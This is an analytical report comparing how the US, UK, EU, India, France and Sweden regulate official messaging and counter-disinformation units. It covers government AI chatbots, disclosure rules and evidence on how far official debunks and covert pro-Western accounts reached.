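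Enforcement is weak. An agency that breaks the ban has spent money it did not legally have, which violates the Antideficiency Act, and it must report this to the president and Congress. An official who knowingly breaks the ban risks a fine of up to $5,000 or two years in prison. But GAO can't punish anyone, and agencies have disputed its findings. *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts* (Davis, 2006) reports that the Education Department rejected the 2005 rulings and that GAO restated them the following July. In its report to GAO, EPA (2016) called its violations "alleged". As the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda* notes, no federal agency monitors official public relations, so a case usually starts when a member of Congress asks for one.

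The partisan category has proved especially hard to use. During the government shutdown of October 2025, a banner on the CDC's website blamed a "Democrat-led government shutdown", and Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate. The banner is plainly partisan in tone, but GAO's test is whether a message has no connection with official duties at all, and this one also told readers that the agency's critical work would continue. PEER, a group that represents public employees, thinks it highly unlikely that the current Justice Department would prosecute anyone for such messages.

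### Messages meant for foreigners

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to inform foreign audiences about the United States, and Congress later barred the department from distributing that material at home. In its 2005 letter, GAO linked those limits to the fear that domestic official news would intrude on a free press and look like an attempt to control public opinion.

Congress loosened the law in a change that took effect in 2013. The State Department and the agency that runs Voice of America may now supply their foreign programmes to Americans on request, but they still may not spend the programme money to influence public opinion in the United States. Reaching Americans by accident does not break the law, so a chatbot on an embassy's website could answer an American who came across it. A campaign that sought out American users would probably be unlawful.

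These limits apply only to those two bodies, and the spending ban covers only messages within the United States, so neither does much to restrict other agencies' covert messaging abroad. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts on X to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine among Filipinos.

### Britain's propriety rules

Britain relies on standards of conduct for officials. Under propriety guidance from the Government Communication Service, which sets standards for civil servants who work in communications, official communication has to concern the government's responsibilities, explain policy objectively and without polemic, stay clear of party politics and justify its cost. The Civil Service Code, which is based on a 2010 statute, also requires civil servants to be honest and impartial.

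An independent regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority, rules on complaints about government adverts. In 2013 it found that Home Office vans telling illegal immigrants to go home had carried a misleading arrest figure. It does not rule on compliance with the propriety rules, which have not always prevented the government from concealing its role. The Guardian reported in 2016 that a Home Office counter-terrorism unit was behind a campaign called Help for Syria, whose workers talked to thousands of students at university fairs and delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes. The students and householders did not know that the government was involved.

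The communication service also has a policy on generative AI, which forbids officials to use it to mislead or to deliver communications to the public without human oversight. Wider government guidance asks departments to tell people when they are talking to a machine. The oversight rule suits a leaflet, which an official can read before it goes out. A chatbot's answers reach citizens before any official can read them, so overseeing a chatbot has to mean testing the system beforehand and sampling its conversations afterwards.

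### The EU's AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear on official messages. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Amendments in 2026 kept both dates but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence how people vote, to December 2027 or later.

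The ban on manipulation covers only techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that argues openly for vaccination with accurate evidence is far from meeting these conditions, and the Commission's guidelines treat ordinary lawful persuasion as outside the ban.

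The European disclosure duty is easier to breach, but it requires the provider to disclose that people are dealing with a machine, whereas the American rule requires the agency to disclose that the message comes from the government. An account called "Clean Water Bot" could meet the European duty without naming the ministry that runs it. Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security, and a counter-disinformation unit might well claim that exemption.

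### A government that judged claims about itself

India tried to give official labels legal force. In April 2023 the government amended its internet rules so that platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host anything about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. A platform that ignored the rules would lose its legal immunity for what its users post, according to an order by the Supreme Court of India (2024). Kunal Kamra, a comedian and political satirist, sued within days, and associations of editors and magazines followed, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*.

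In January 2024, two Bombay High Court judges split on the rule. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck it down, and Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it. The government set up the unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. In September, a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel, and the High Court struck down the rule.

The reasons are in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024). India's constitution lists the only grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and falsehood is not one of them. Chandurkar agreed with Patel that freedom of speech includes no separate "right to the truth" that the state must secure by filtering what citizens read. The government was also the judge of its own complaint, and he did not think a later appeal to the courts cured this. The rule did not define "misleading" or set out how the unit should decide. It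 applied whether or not the person posting knew a claim was false, and it exposed online articles to a penalty that the same words in a printed newspaper would not attract. Chandurkar concluded that platforms would censor themselves and that the ministry had created new law that the parent statute did not allow.

Gokhale reasonably answered that a platform could add a disclaimer and leave the post up, that a court would have the last word, and that it was unfair to presume officials were biased just because the government had appointed them. Her first point is the weakest in practice, since a company that risks losing its immunity over a user's post has a strong reason to delete it.

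The government appealed about 400 days late, according to Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal and sent it to three judges, but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime. Chief Justice Surya Kant called online misinformation dangerous and said any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*.

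The ruling leaves the Indian government free to speak. Its Press Information Bureau has published fact-checks since 2019 and can continue, because the judges objected to the penalty attached to the unit's verdicts. A government AI assistant that tells a citizen that a story about a minister is false has the same conflict of interest as the unit, but the publisher does not lose legal protection as a result.

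### Two test cases

Suppose a tax authority runs a chatbot under its own name, and another department uses an AI account to reply to people who criticise a policy, without disclosing that the government runs the account or that it uses AI.

| Rule | Labelled tax chatbot | Unlabelled AI account |
|---|---|---|
| US free-speech law | No obstacle | Probably no obstacle, unless it threatens people |
| US propaganda ban | Lawful if it avoids party politics and self-praise | Covert propaganda if the audience is in the United States |
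| Smith-Mundt | Does not apply | Applies only if the State Department or the Voice of America agency runs it |
| UK propriety rules | Allowed, with human oversight | Breach of the honesty standard, for the government itself to punish |
| EU AI Act | Must be recognisable as a machine | Unlawful until it discloses that it is a machine |
| Indian ruling | Not affected | Not affected, unless its verdicts carry a penalty |

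The tax chatbot could still break these rules if it offered users a button that posted "I've just learned how fair the new tax rules are" from their own accounts without crediting the agency, repeating the mistake of the Thunderclap campaign. But none of these rules would compensate a taxpayer who paid a penalty after the chatbot gave the wrong deadline. American law gives such a taxpayer particularly little help. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to restore benefits that a retired Navy worker had lost by following a government employee's mistaken advice, because Congress had not authorised the payment.

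The unlabelled account is the clearest violation in the table, and it would be easy to fix. GAO accepted a handle such as @EPAWater as sufficient identification, so showing an official name beside every reply would probably satisfy the spending ban. Naming the department only on the account's profile page might not, since most people would see just the reply. In Europe the account would also have to disclose that it is a machine. Neither label would settle whether a department should answer its critics one by one. Doing so requires collecting their posts, and the US Privacy Act generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights. The persuasion experiments bear on how much a label would reduce the account's influence.

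### A proposal for agency interfaces

Disclosure does not stop an openly official chatbot from being slanted. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, addresses this problem for one kind of system. He wants American agencies to offer chatbots that explain proposed regulations to the people they would affect, with citations to the underlying documents. An agency could tilt such a chatbot without lying, by stressing benefits, playing down costs or describing the alternatives uncharitably. Press offices already do this, but people may trust a slanted account more when it seems to come from a neutral machine.

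Caputo would require agencies by law to present credible alternatives and the strongest arguments for them. The White House office that reviews regulations, or an independent body of AI experts, would check samples of the chatbot's answers for balance. The interface's design could become part of the official record of the decision, and anyone who found that an agency had broken the rules could sue to have the regulation reversed.

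The threat of losing the regulation gives this more force than a GAO opinion has. Sampling also suits a system that gives each person a different answer, because no one can tell from a single conversation that the costs always come last. The choice of reviewer is the weak point, because the White House office answers to the president whose policy the chatbot is explaining. An expert body in the executive branch might do little better, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that Congress could not shield the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Caputo describes that ruling in the same article. GAO, which belongs to Congress, would be harder for a president to control, but it would need far more staff and access to the conversations.

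The proposal also works only when there is a regulation to reverse. If a health department's assistant gave a slanted account of a vaccine, or a tax authority's assistant praised a budget that Parliament or Congress had already passed, a judge would have no pending rule to strike down. The duty to present alternatives also fits some of these conversations better than others, because a budget has serious opponents whose case an assistant could present and a filing deadline does not.

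## How different countries built their units, and which lasted

Whether outsiders can check an official message depends on how the government set up the office that sends it. The Global Engagement Center was governed by a statute and overseen by an inspector general. The East StratCom Task Force has no statute but publishes its cases, and the British team has neither a statute nor a public record. Among other units, an American board collapsed within weeks, while a French service and a Swedish agency still operate.

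### The Disinformation Governance Board

The US Department of Homeland Security announced the Disinformation Governance Board on 27 April 2022. Several of the department's offices already dealt with false claims, such as smugglers' promises to migrants and Russian propaganda. The department wanted the board to set common standards for these offices and make sure they respected privacy and free speech. The board had no operational powers, so it could not have asked a platform to remove anything.

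The department explained little of this at first. Republicans compared the board to the Ministry of Truth, the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*, and many attacks targeted the board's director, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, personally. The department paused the board on 18 May, three weeks after announcing it, and Jankowicz resigned. An advisory council then concluded that the department did not need a separate board, and the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, abolished it in August.

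The board had not judged any posts, so its critics were reacting to its name and what they imagined it would do. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, still blames politically motivated lies for its failure. She has an obvious stake in that account, and the advisory council's conclusion suggests that the board also failed because the department could not show why it needed it.

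### France and Sweden

France set up VIGINUM by decree in July 2021, under the office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. It detects and describes foreign digital interference in French public debate. According to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), it has exposed several operations, including Russian-linked ones around the Paris Olympics. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told Martin's news outlet that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. She said it doesn't investigate domestic actors or decide whether individual claims are true, partly to avoid comparisons with Orwell.

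VIGINUM's decree defines an operation by four conditions: a foreign state or organisation is involved; the spread is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate; the claims are manifestly inaccurate or misleading; and they could harm the nation's fundamental interests. VIGINUM therefore does consider truth, but only when claims are plainly false or misleading and the other three conditions also hold.

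The same decree created an ethics and scientific committee to monitor the service's work. A member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chairs it, and the other members come from fields such as the judiciary, diplomacy, research and the media. The committee reports every year and can make recommendations, but it cannot stop an investigation. A second decree, in December 2021, limited the personal data that VIGINUM may collect from platforms. The committee is a modest check, but none of the other units has had a standing outside body devoted solely to monitoring it.

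Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022. According to the House of Lords Library, its main task is to support public bodies, companies and organisations and to strengthen the population's resilience. It also identifies and analyses misleading information operations directed at Sweden. Swedish constitutional law bars ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, which gives the agency more distance from politicians than the British team or the Global Engagement Center had.

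### The designs side by side

| Feature | Global Engagement Center | East StratCom | British team | Governance Board | VIGINUM | Swedish agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Foreign, but named some American sites | Foreign, mainly pro-Kremlin | Content aimed at UK audiences | Threats to US security | Foreign | Foreign |
| What it judges | Conduct and content | Mainly content | Mainly content | Nothing; internal standards only | Mainly conduct | Conduct and content |
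| Legal basis | Executive order, then a statute with an expiry date | Request by EU leaders | No statute | Department's charter | Decree | Government ordinance |
| Outside oversight | Inspector general, Congress | Court of Auditors, Ombudsman | Ministers answer to Parliament | None before it closed | Ethics committee | Sweden's general watchdogs |
| Published cases | Some reports | Searchable database | Almost none | None | Reports on operations | Some reports |
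| Appeal | Courts only | Online correction form | Courts, in theory | None | Courts only | Courts and ombudsman |
| Who speaks | The centre and its grantees | The task force | Departments | Nobody | The service and ministers | The agency |
| Outcome | Expired in 2024 | Operating since 2015 | Operating since 2019, renamed | Paused after three weeks | Operating since 2021 | Operating since 2022 |

The choice between judging conduct and judging content matters most for free speech. In 2023 rumours of a bedbug plague spread through France, some of them blaming Ukrainian refugees. The following year a French minister said Russian-linked accounts had amplified the panic, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). British media, including the BBC, had carried the story. An office that judged content would have had to decide how bad the infestation was, and perhaps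 to label people who had honestly complained about it, while one that judged conduct would have had to show only that the accounts pushing the story were fake or coordinated.

The committee, which scrutinises the UK Foreign Office, also describes more than 1,300 accounts on X that posed as young Scottish supporters of independence and had been viewed more than 224 million times. No office could call support for independence disinformation, since 1.6 million Scots voted for it in 2014, but the accounts' behaviour showed they were fake. They began praising Iran's supreme leader after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, then returned to posting about Scotland. Many stopped posting when Iran's internet went down.

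Another of the committee's examples is much weaker. A researcher at King's College London counted Reddit posts calling London "dangerous" or "lawless" and found a rise from 874 in 2008 to 258,444 in 2024. Some of the accounts appear to be AI-generated, but nobody knows who runs them, so a conduct-based office would have to keep investigating. A content-based office could group a Londoner's complaint about crime with a bot's.

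Judging conduct is difficult because proof of foreign control is hard to find. Jon Roozenbeek, a researcher at King's College London, told the committee that the actors deliberately hide their links to a state. Britain made foreign interference a crime in 2023, but Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, told Martin that the offence had been hard to use for the same reason. A conduct-based office also does not address false rumours that citizens invent, however much harm they do.

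A government AI assistant can't copy the French solution. Someone who pastes an article into a chatbot and asks whether it is true wants a judgement of the content, and the chatbot usually has no information about the accounts that spread the article. Its operators could let it report an official finding that a foreign network had pushed a story, as long as it also explained that the story might still be true.

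Publishing cases helps outsiders find errors, but it also exposes a unit to attack. The Dutch parliament could ask for the abolition of EUvsDisinfo because publishers had read their own entries. British ministers answered 69 written parliamentary questions about their unit in two years, according to Powerbase, but published almost nothing about its work. The unit survived, and a minister confirmed in a January 2026 letter, summarised in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026), that it still monitored information threats. Judging designs only by how long units last would therefore encourage governments to publish less.

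Having a statute didn't keep the Global Engagement Center open, but it gave critics a standard to judge the centre by. The Daily Wire and its fellow plaintiffs could argue that the centre had spent money outside the purpose Congress set. Nobody can make that argument about the British team, because no statute sets out its purpose.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience as part of a wider plan, the European Democracy Shield. Member states would join voluntarily, and the centre would connect existing national and EU networks that share warnings about foreign manipulation. Voluntary membership avoids a fight over national powers, but in one such EU network, the Rapid Alert System, a minority of governments did most of the work. Britain's Europe minister told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the country was looking at the plan "with interest".

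### Britain's National Centre for Information Defence

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the British centre at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, giving it the task "to detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. *UK gears up for fight against Russia's disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) reports that he justified the centre by saying Russian agencies had used bots, fake websites and falsified newspaper articles, forged the branding of 28 British organisations, and tried to interfere in the 2019 general election. He said the Kremlin spent about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information and warned that AI would multiply the threat. He also linked people's vulnerability to disinformation with poverty and unemployment, and offered to share British experience with other countries, as Britain had already done with Moldova.

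Two parliamentary committees had asked for such a body. The science and technology committee recommended a single organisation against state disinformation in July 2025. In March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee found that seven departments shared the work, under a structure built mainly to protect elections, and judged that the system favoured discussion over action. It wanted a public-facing centre established in statute and overseen by Parliament. A separate official review by Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, asked for a clear lead minister and lead official, and cited the French and Swedish bodies as examples.

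The government replied on 8 June that it would take the recommendation into account. Eight days later Emily Thornberry, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, pressed the Europe minister, Stephen Doughty, in the Commons. He said he could not yet make that promise, according to the record on Westminster Brief. Burnham, who had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, made it three months later.

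He left most of the design open. The Cabinet Office is leading the early work, and Martin found no decision on the centre's powers or on what "disrupt" would mean. Britain has so far disrupted foreign networks through sanctions, seizures of web domains, police action and, against the Islamic State, cyber operations, but these powers belong to different bodies. Williams-Dunning noted that VIGINUM has no explicit mandate to disrupt, so Burnham's plan goes beyond the French model. She also saw "a real difference" between a unit inside the Cabinet Office and an agency accountable to Parliament. Joe Devanny of King's College London thought the plan could mean anything from a new label on existing work to a serious rethink. Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) reports that the centre's remit was still undefined nearly two months after the speech.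 It recommends that the centre join a European network of organisations that respond to such campaigns.

Supporters often point to the National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016 and brought scattered expertise into one public-facing organisation. Both the Foreign Affairs Committee and RUSI's *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency* use it as a model. The comparison works less well for legitimacy than for coordination, because nobody has a lawful interest in sending malware, while most of what a disinformation office reads is lawful speech. The cyber centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees. Placing a disinformation office there would bring it under that committee's oversight, which the existing British team lacks, but would also put an office concerned with public debate inside an intelligence agency.

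Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the new centre vital but argues that Britain must also make better use of the resources it already has. Pryce (2026) makes a more detailed case in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, published by the think tank CEPA. He proposes four questions for the centre to ask about any operation: who runs it, how they are funded, what technical systems they rely on and what else the network does against Britain. None of them concerns whether a claim is true. Pryce would exclude manipulation by domestic actors and genuine speech of any kind from the centre's work. He wants the centre to have legal powers, a wide remit to investigate and matching safeguards, including scrutiny by Parliament.

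Pryce's boundary is less firm than it looks. The hostile actors he would cover include individuals who amplify extremist narratives in Britain, and there he links to an article about Elon Musk's part in British politics. Musk posts under his own name, so a centre that investigated his posts would be judging opinions, not exposing hidden conduct. Pryce would also cover covert foreign funding of think tanks and street protests. Such a centre could reasonably expose secret funders, but most of the staff and marchers would be British, and many would not know where the money came from.

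Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch expects this kind of drift. In *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (2026), he accepts that Russian troll farms are a threat but warns that work against them can spread into domestic politics. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, had said that the government was "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". Hurfurt responds with the example of the 77th Brigade, which officials had presented as focused abroad before its soldiers collected British citizens' posts during the pandemic. The government's own files support this precedent. It shows that a minister's assurance is a poor safeguard, but not that a statutory limit enforced by somebody outside government would fail in the same way, because Britain has never tried one.

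Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, has the opposite worry. Markovic reports that she welcomed the centre but warned that it leaves domestic misinformation untouched. Riots are a difficult case for both positions. The government has been looking at reports that linked riots in Belfast and Southampton in 2026 to foreign agitation. But foreign accounts can only amplify a rumour to people ready to believe it, and the people who pass it on are mostly local. A centre that monitored only foreign accounts would deal with just part of the problem, but if it followed the rumour it would soon be collecting citizens' posts.

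Jankowicz supports the centre and approves of its name and of Burnham's emphasis on people's own resilience, but she criticises the launch. She argues that Burnham should have explained what the centre will do and, above all, what it won't do, such as censor domestic speech, because people who distrust the government will otherwise make their own assumptions. She also thinks it was a mistake to use the amplification of far-right narratives as an example, because talking about false claims that lead people to lose their savings or their votes would not have sounded like an attack on one side.

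Nigel Farage, who leads the right-wing party Reform UK, called the centre a Ministry of Truth within 12 hours. Pryce replied that there was no evidence for this, since nobody had yet decided the centre's scope and powers. Pryce was right, but without those decisions ministers also had no rules to point to when they denied the charge.

### American embassies and the cable of March 2026

The United States closed its central office and then gave part of the work to its embassies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the Global Engagement Center's successor, and a year later, at the end of March 2026, he signed a cable directing embassies and consulates to campaign against foreign propaganda. *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (Klonick, 2026) lists the cable's five goals: to counter hostile messages, widen access to information, expose what adversaries do,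 support local voices sympathetic to American interests, and tell "America's story". The cable recommends the social media platform X by name, particularly its Community Notes, and unspecified AI tools. It also instructs embassies to align their work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units.

Embassies are supposed to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders to deliver US-funded messages, so that the messages seem to come from the community. This goes further than the Global Engagement Center's founding order, which encouraged partners to make their own content. The practice would probably be unlawful covert propaganda if it targeted Americans.

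Klonick, a law professor, objects that the cable ends the separation between the state and the platforms. She points out that the political coalition behind Murthy v. Missouri had called cooperation between government and platforms censorship, and now runs a government that endorses one platform for its own messaging. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the two cases differ in law because an embassy that posts on X, or praises it, isn't asking anyone to remove speech. The greater risk is that X's owner, Elon Musk, who has worked for the government, could favour its messages without being asked.

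The practical objections are stronger. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, notes that the State Department no longer has an office to coordinate the work, and that embassies are being asked to confront well-funded campaigns that have run for years. Uren had dealt with the Global Engagement Center and thought well of it, so he is not a neutral judge, but his point about capacity doesn't depend on his opinion of the centre. He adds that the Pentagon uses deception for narrow military purposes, while diplomats want to win friends over the long term. A link with psychological operations could make foreigners doubt even an embassy's honest messages. The administration has also cut funding for broadcasters such as Voice of America, which foreign audiences might trust more because they work at arm's length from the government.

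Community Notes is also the wrong tool for much of this work. It lets users attach context to a post, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Uren explains that it checks facts but doesn't uncover the campaigns behind false posts, and that a hostile group can block a note by faking disagreement. Notes appear under pseudonyms, so if a diplomat wrote one and Americans saw it, the government would be addressing its own citizens without identifying itself, which GAO faulted in the Thunderclap case.

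The Daily Wire decree, which took effect about a week after the cable, forbids the State Department to promote fact-checking tools whose makers market them for checking Americans' speech. Community Notes works on Americans' posts as well as Russian ones, so the decree may cover it. The department could reply that it recommends the tool only against foreign propaganda, and a judge might accept that. But the decree's test depends partly on how X markets the tool, not only on what the department intends.

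### Why six cases cannot show what kept a unit alive

The table covers too few units to show which design feature explains why some lasted. Even if each of the seven features came in only two forms, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible designs, and six units can cover at most six of them. Many different explanations will fit these cases equally well.

Both units that closed were American, so anything peculiar to the United States could explain why they closed and others survived, including its free-speech law, its party politics and its habit of litigation. VIGINUM's survival is weak evidence that judging conduct rather than content protects a unit, because the British team judges content and is also still operating.

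Even these few cases show that a statute and regular inspection don't guarantee survival, since the Global Engagement Center had both and still closed. They also show that a secretive unit can last, as the British team has. The two American offices had very different designs, one a large grant-maker and the other a committee that never started work, yet both closed over the same accusation. That is some evidence that American politics mattered more than either design.

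Partisan change is the most plausible rival explanation, but it fits the record only in part. Power passed from one main party to another in Sweden in 2022 and in Britain in 2024, and both countries' units carried on. In the United States, one party had made opposition to such offices part of its programme. Yet the Governance Board was shut down under the president whose officials had created it, and the Global Engagement Center expired in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, because Congress didn't renew it. Only the Center's successor was closed by a new administration.

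The level of threat from Russia may explain why European countries, which are closer to it, kept their units, but it doesn't easily explain the American case. The Governance Board collapsed less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when American officials were especially worried about Russian propaganda. The explanation is also hard to test. Cardiff University researchers concluded that no framework exists for estimating how foreign campaigns affect the UK, and that most analysis relies on reach and engagement figures designed for marketing (Cardiff University, 2026). Russia's spending is no better a measure of the threat, since the British Foreign Office told the Foreign Affairs Committee that much of Russia's output is of poor quality and gets little genuine interaction. Governments may be responding to how threatened they feel, which depends partly on what their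 own units tell them.

How hard a unit is to close may matter more than any of the seven features. The Global Engagement Center's authority had an end date, so its opponents only had to stop Congress from renewing it. The Dutch parliament asked in 2018 for EUvsDisinfo to be abolished, but failed because one government could not undo what all the member states had agreed. VIGINUM rests on a decree, which a hostile French government could repeal without a vote in parliament. The British centre has no legal basis yet. If it stays a unit inside the Cabinet Office, a future prime minister could close it as easily as Burnham announced it. The statute the Foreign Affairs Committee wants would force a new government to argue in Parliament for closing it.

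## How far official counter-messages reached

A counter-disinformation unit can operate for years without changing anyone's mind. To find out whether its messages worked, researchers need to know how many people saw them, how those people reacted and what they would have believed otherwise. Governments can usually supply the number of people reached, and platforms can supply some of the data on reactions. It is much harder to find out what people would have believed without the messages, and most of the evidence on real campaigns doesn't show this.

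### Arguing with Islamic State supporters

The Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, the State Department office that preceded the Global Engagement Center, ran an English-language campaign called Think Again Turn Away. It began in December 2013, according to a student research poster, *The Impact of the U.S. State Department "Think Again Turn Away" Campaign* (2016). Carroll (2014) reported in *The State Department Is Fighting With ISIL on Twitter* that the department expanded the work on Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube in June 2014. Staff replied directly to Islamic State messages and posted under the department's seal, so readers could see who was speaking.

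Arguing in public was sometimes awkward for the account. VICE's *Think Again Turn Away* lists stories about an exchange over an image that Islamic State said showed soldiers raping a woman, and about photographs of dead Islamic State fighters that the account tweeted and then deleted.

The American Security Project, a think tank, thought it unclear whether the campaign was achieving its goal, and so hard to know what to change. It quoted Abu Khalid, a Western supporter of Islamic State, who said the officials would never change anybody and were "only enraging people". His view is weak evidence of the campaign's effect, because a campaign can anger committed supporters and still deter an undecided reader from supporting the group.

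In late 2015 six outside experts, including people from Google and Twitter, reviewed the US government's messaging against Islamic State. They doubted that the government could be a credible voice against the group, according to Miller's Washington Post story, *Panel Casts Doubt on U.S. Propaganda Efforts Against ISIS*. Engadget's *US considers rebranding its anti-ISIS propaganda* (2015) adds that the experts questioned whether the government should run such a programme at all. They did support enlisting Middle Eastern allies and publicising the accounts of Islamic State defectors, according to a passage of the Post's story that the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2015) quoted.

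The panel's report was not public at the time, and the press accounts describe expert judgement, not a measurement of the audience. MERIP's *Think Again Turn Away from Lousy Public Diplomacy* (2015) attributes the lack of credibility to the invasion of Iraq, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and drone killings, which had already discredited the United States. If so, better-written posts would not have helped much, but it is unclear how much of the trouble came from America's record and how much from clumsy posts.

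The Global Engagement Center replaced the office three months after the review. It relied on partners, in line with the panel's advice, but then had to supervise these outside messengers. Auditors later found that it did this badly.

### Who reads EUvsDisinfo

EUvsDisinfo has much better audience figures. The EEAS (2025) reported that the project's content reached at least 38.8 million people in 2024, up from about 20.3 million in 2023. It attributed most of this 91% increase to posting more often on social media, so the figure partly measures how much the team published. If the total adds up figures from different platforms, it counts twice anyone who saw one post on Facebook and another on X.

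Far fewer people visit the EUvsDisinfo website. SerpCheck's *EUvsDisinfo*, a traffic estimate that gives no source for its figures, puts monthly visits at between 109,000 and 170,000 from February to May 2025. That rate would mean about 1.6 million visits a year, or four visits for every hundred people the EEAS counted as reached in 2024. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the audience sees a post without visiting the site.

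Visitors seem to stay a long time. The EEAS reports an average session of more than 14 minutes and says newsletter subscriptions grew by 15% in 2024. A few very long sessions could account for that average, since nine one-minute visits and one of 131 minutes also average 14 minutes. But long sessions would also make sense if journalists and researchers use the database as a reference work.

Evidence about who cites EUvsDisinfo supports the same conclusion. *Misinformation and its stakeholders in Europe* (2020) counted how often pairs of websites were mentioned together. EUvsDisinfo appeared with the sites of the European Commission (185 times), The Atlantic (178), the Pew Research Center (81) and CSIS, a Washington think tank (49). People who mention these sites together are more likely to work on disinformation than to believe it, though the counts do not show whether they approved of EUvsDisinfo.

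The database also reaches AI researchers, whom visitor figures hardly capture. *PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting fake news, describes a dataset of about 400 English articles drawn from the EUvsDisinfo database, which by then held 18,464 cases. The researchers did not check the articles because EUvsDisinfo had already classified them. If an entry were wrong, as the EEAS admitted its Dutch entries had been in 2018, a program that judged the article correctly would be marked wrong. Developers who tuned their program to score well on such data could build the EEAS's mistakes into it.

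### Debunks and false claims about Ukraine

The closest thing to evidence of success for EUvsDisinfo comes from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation* (Singh, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2022) covers 454 debunks published between February and April 2022, 110 written by EUvsDisinfo and the rest by fact-checking organisations. It found 16,549 tweets that linked to the debunks and 62,882 that linked to the false material.

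Tweets linking to the false material got 15.0 retweets on average, compared with 1.8 for tweets linking to debunks, even though the accounts that shared debunks had about three times as many followers. The differences in likes and replies were not statistically significant.

The researchers also asked whether debunks slowed the false claims down. They used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another. Their model predicts each day's disinformation tweets from the previous three days of both kinds of tweet:

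disinfo(*t*) = Σ *αᵢ* disinfo(*t* − *i*) + Σ *βᵢ* debunk(*t* − *i*) + error, for *i* = 1 to 3

The test rejected the hypothesis that all the *β* coefficients were zero, so earlier debunks helped to predict disinformation. Disinformation also helped to predict debunks, as one would expect when fact-checkers respond to rumours. When the researchers used the model to simulate a sudden rise in debunks, disinformation first rose and then fell. Debunks accounted for about 15% of the variation in the model's forecasts of disinformation over 14 days. Singh and colleagues concluded that debunks reduce disinformation, though not immediately.

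That conclusion is too strong, because debunks could predict a fall in false claims without causing it. A massacre or a missile strike prompts false claims within hours and debunks a little later, and then people move on to the next event, so the false claims would fall anyway. The study also pooled EUvsDisinfo with independent fact-checkers, so even a real effect might not come from the official debunks. A firmer finding is that 18% of the debunks closely repeated one that another organisation had already published, often in another language. Translating existing debunks could save much of that work.

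### Hidden accounts and open ones

If audiences distrust official sources, a government may be tempted to hide that its messages come from it. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed accounts that had spent years promoting pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. They gave data on these accounts to the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that maps social networks.

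Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) covers nearly 300,000 tweets by 146 accounts, and profiles and pages on Meta's platforms. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to an openly American messaging programme. The covert accounts posed as local people or independent news outlets, sometimes with AI-generated faces. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin" and Meta listed the United States, but neither company named an organisation.

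Few people engaged with the operation's posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Four Telegram channels linked to the Iranian part of the operation had 1, 4, 48 and 57 subscribers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly stated their connection to the US military.

This suggests that hiding the source gained the operators little, but the evidence is limited. It covers only two open accounts, which may have been older or better promoted, and it compares followers, not likes or shares. It also includes only the covert accounts that the platforms caught, and operators who hid better might have built larger audiences.

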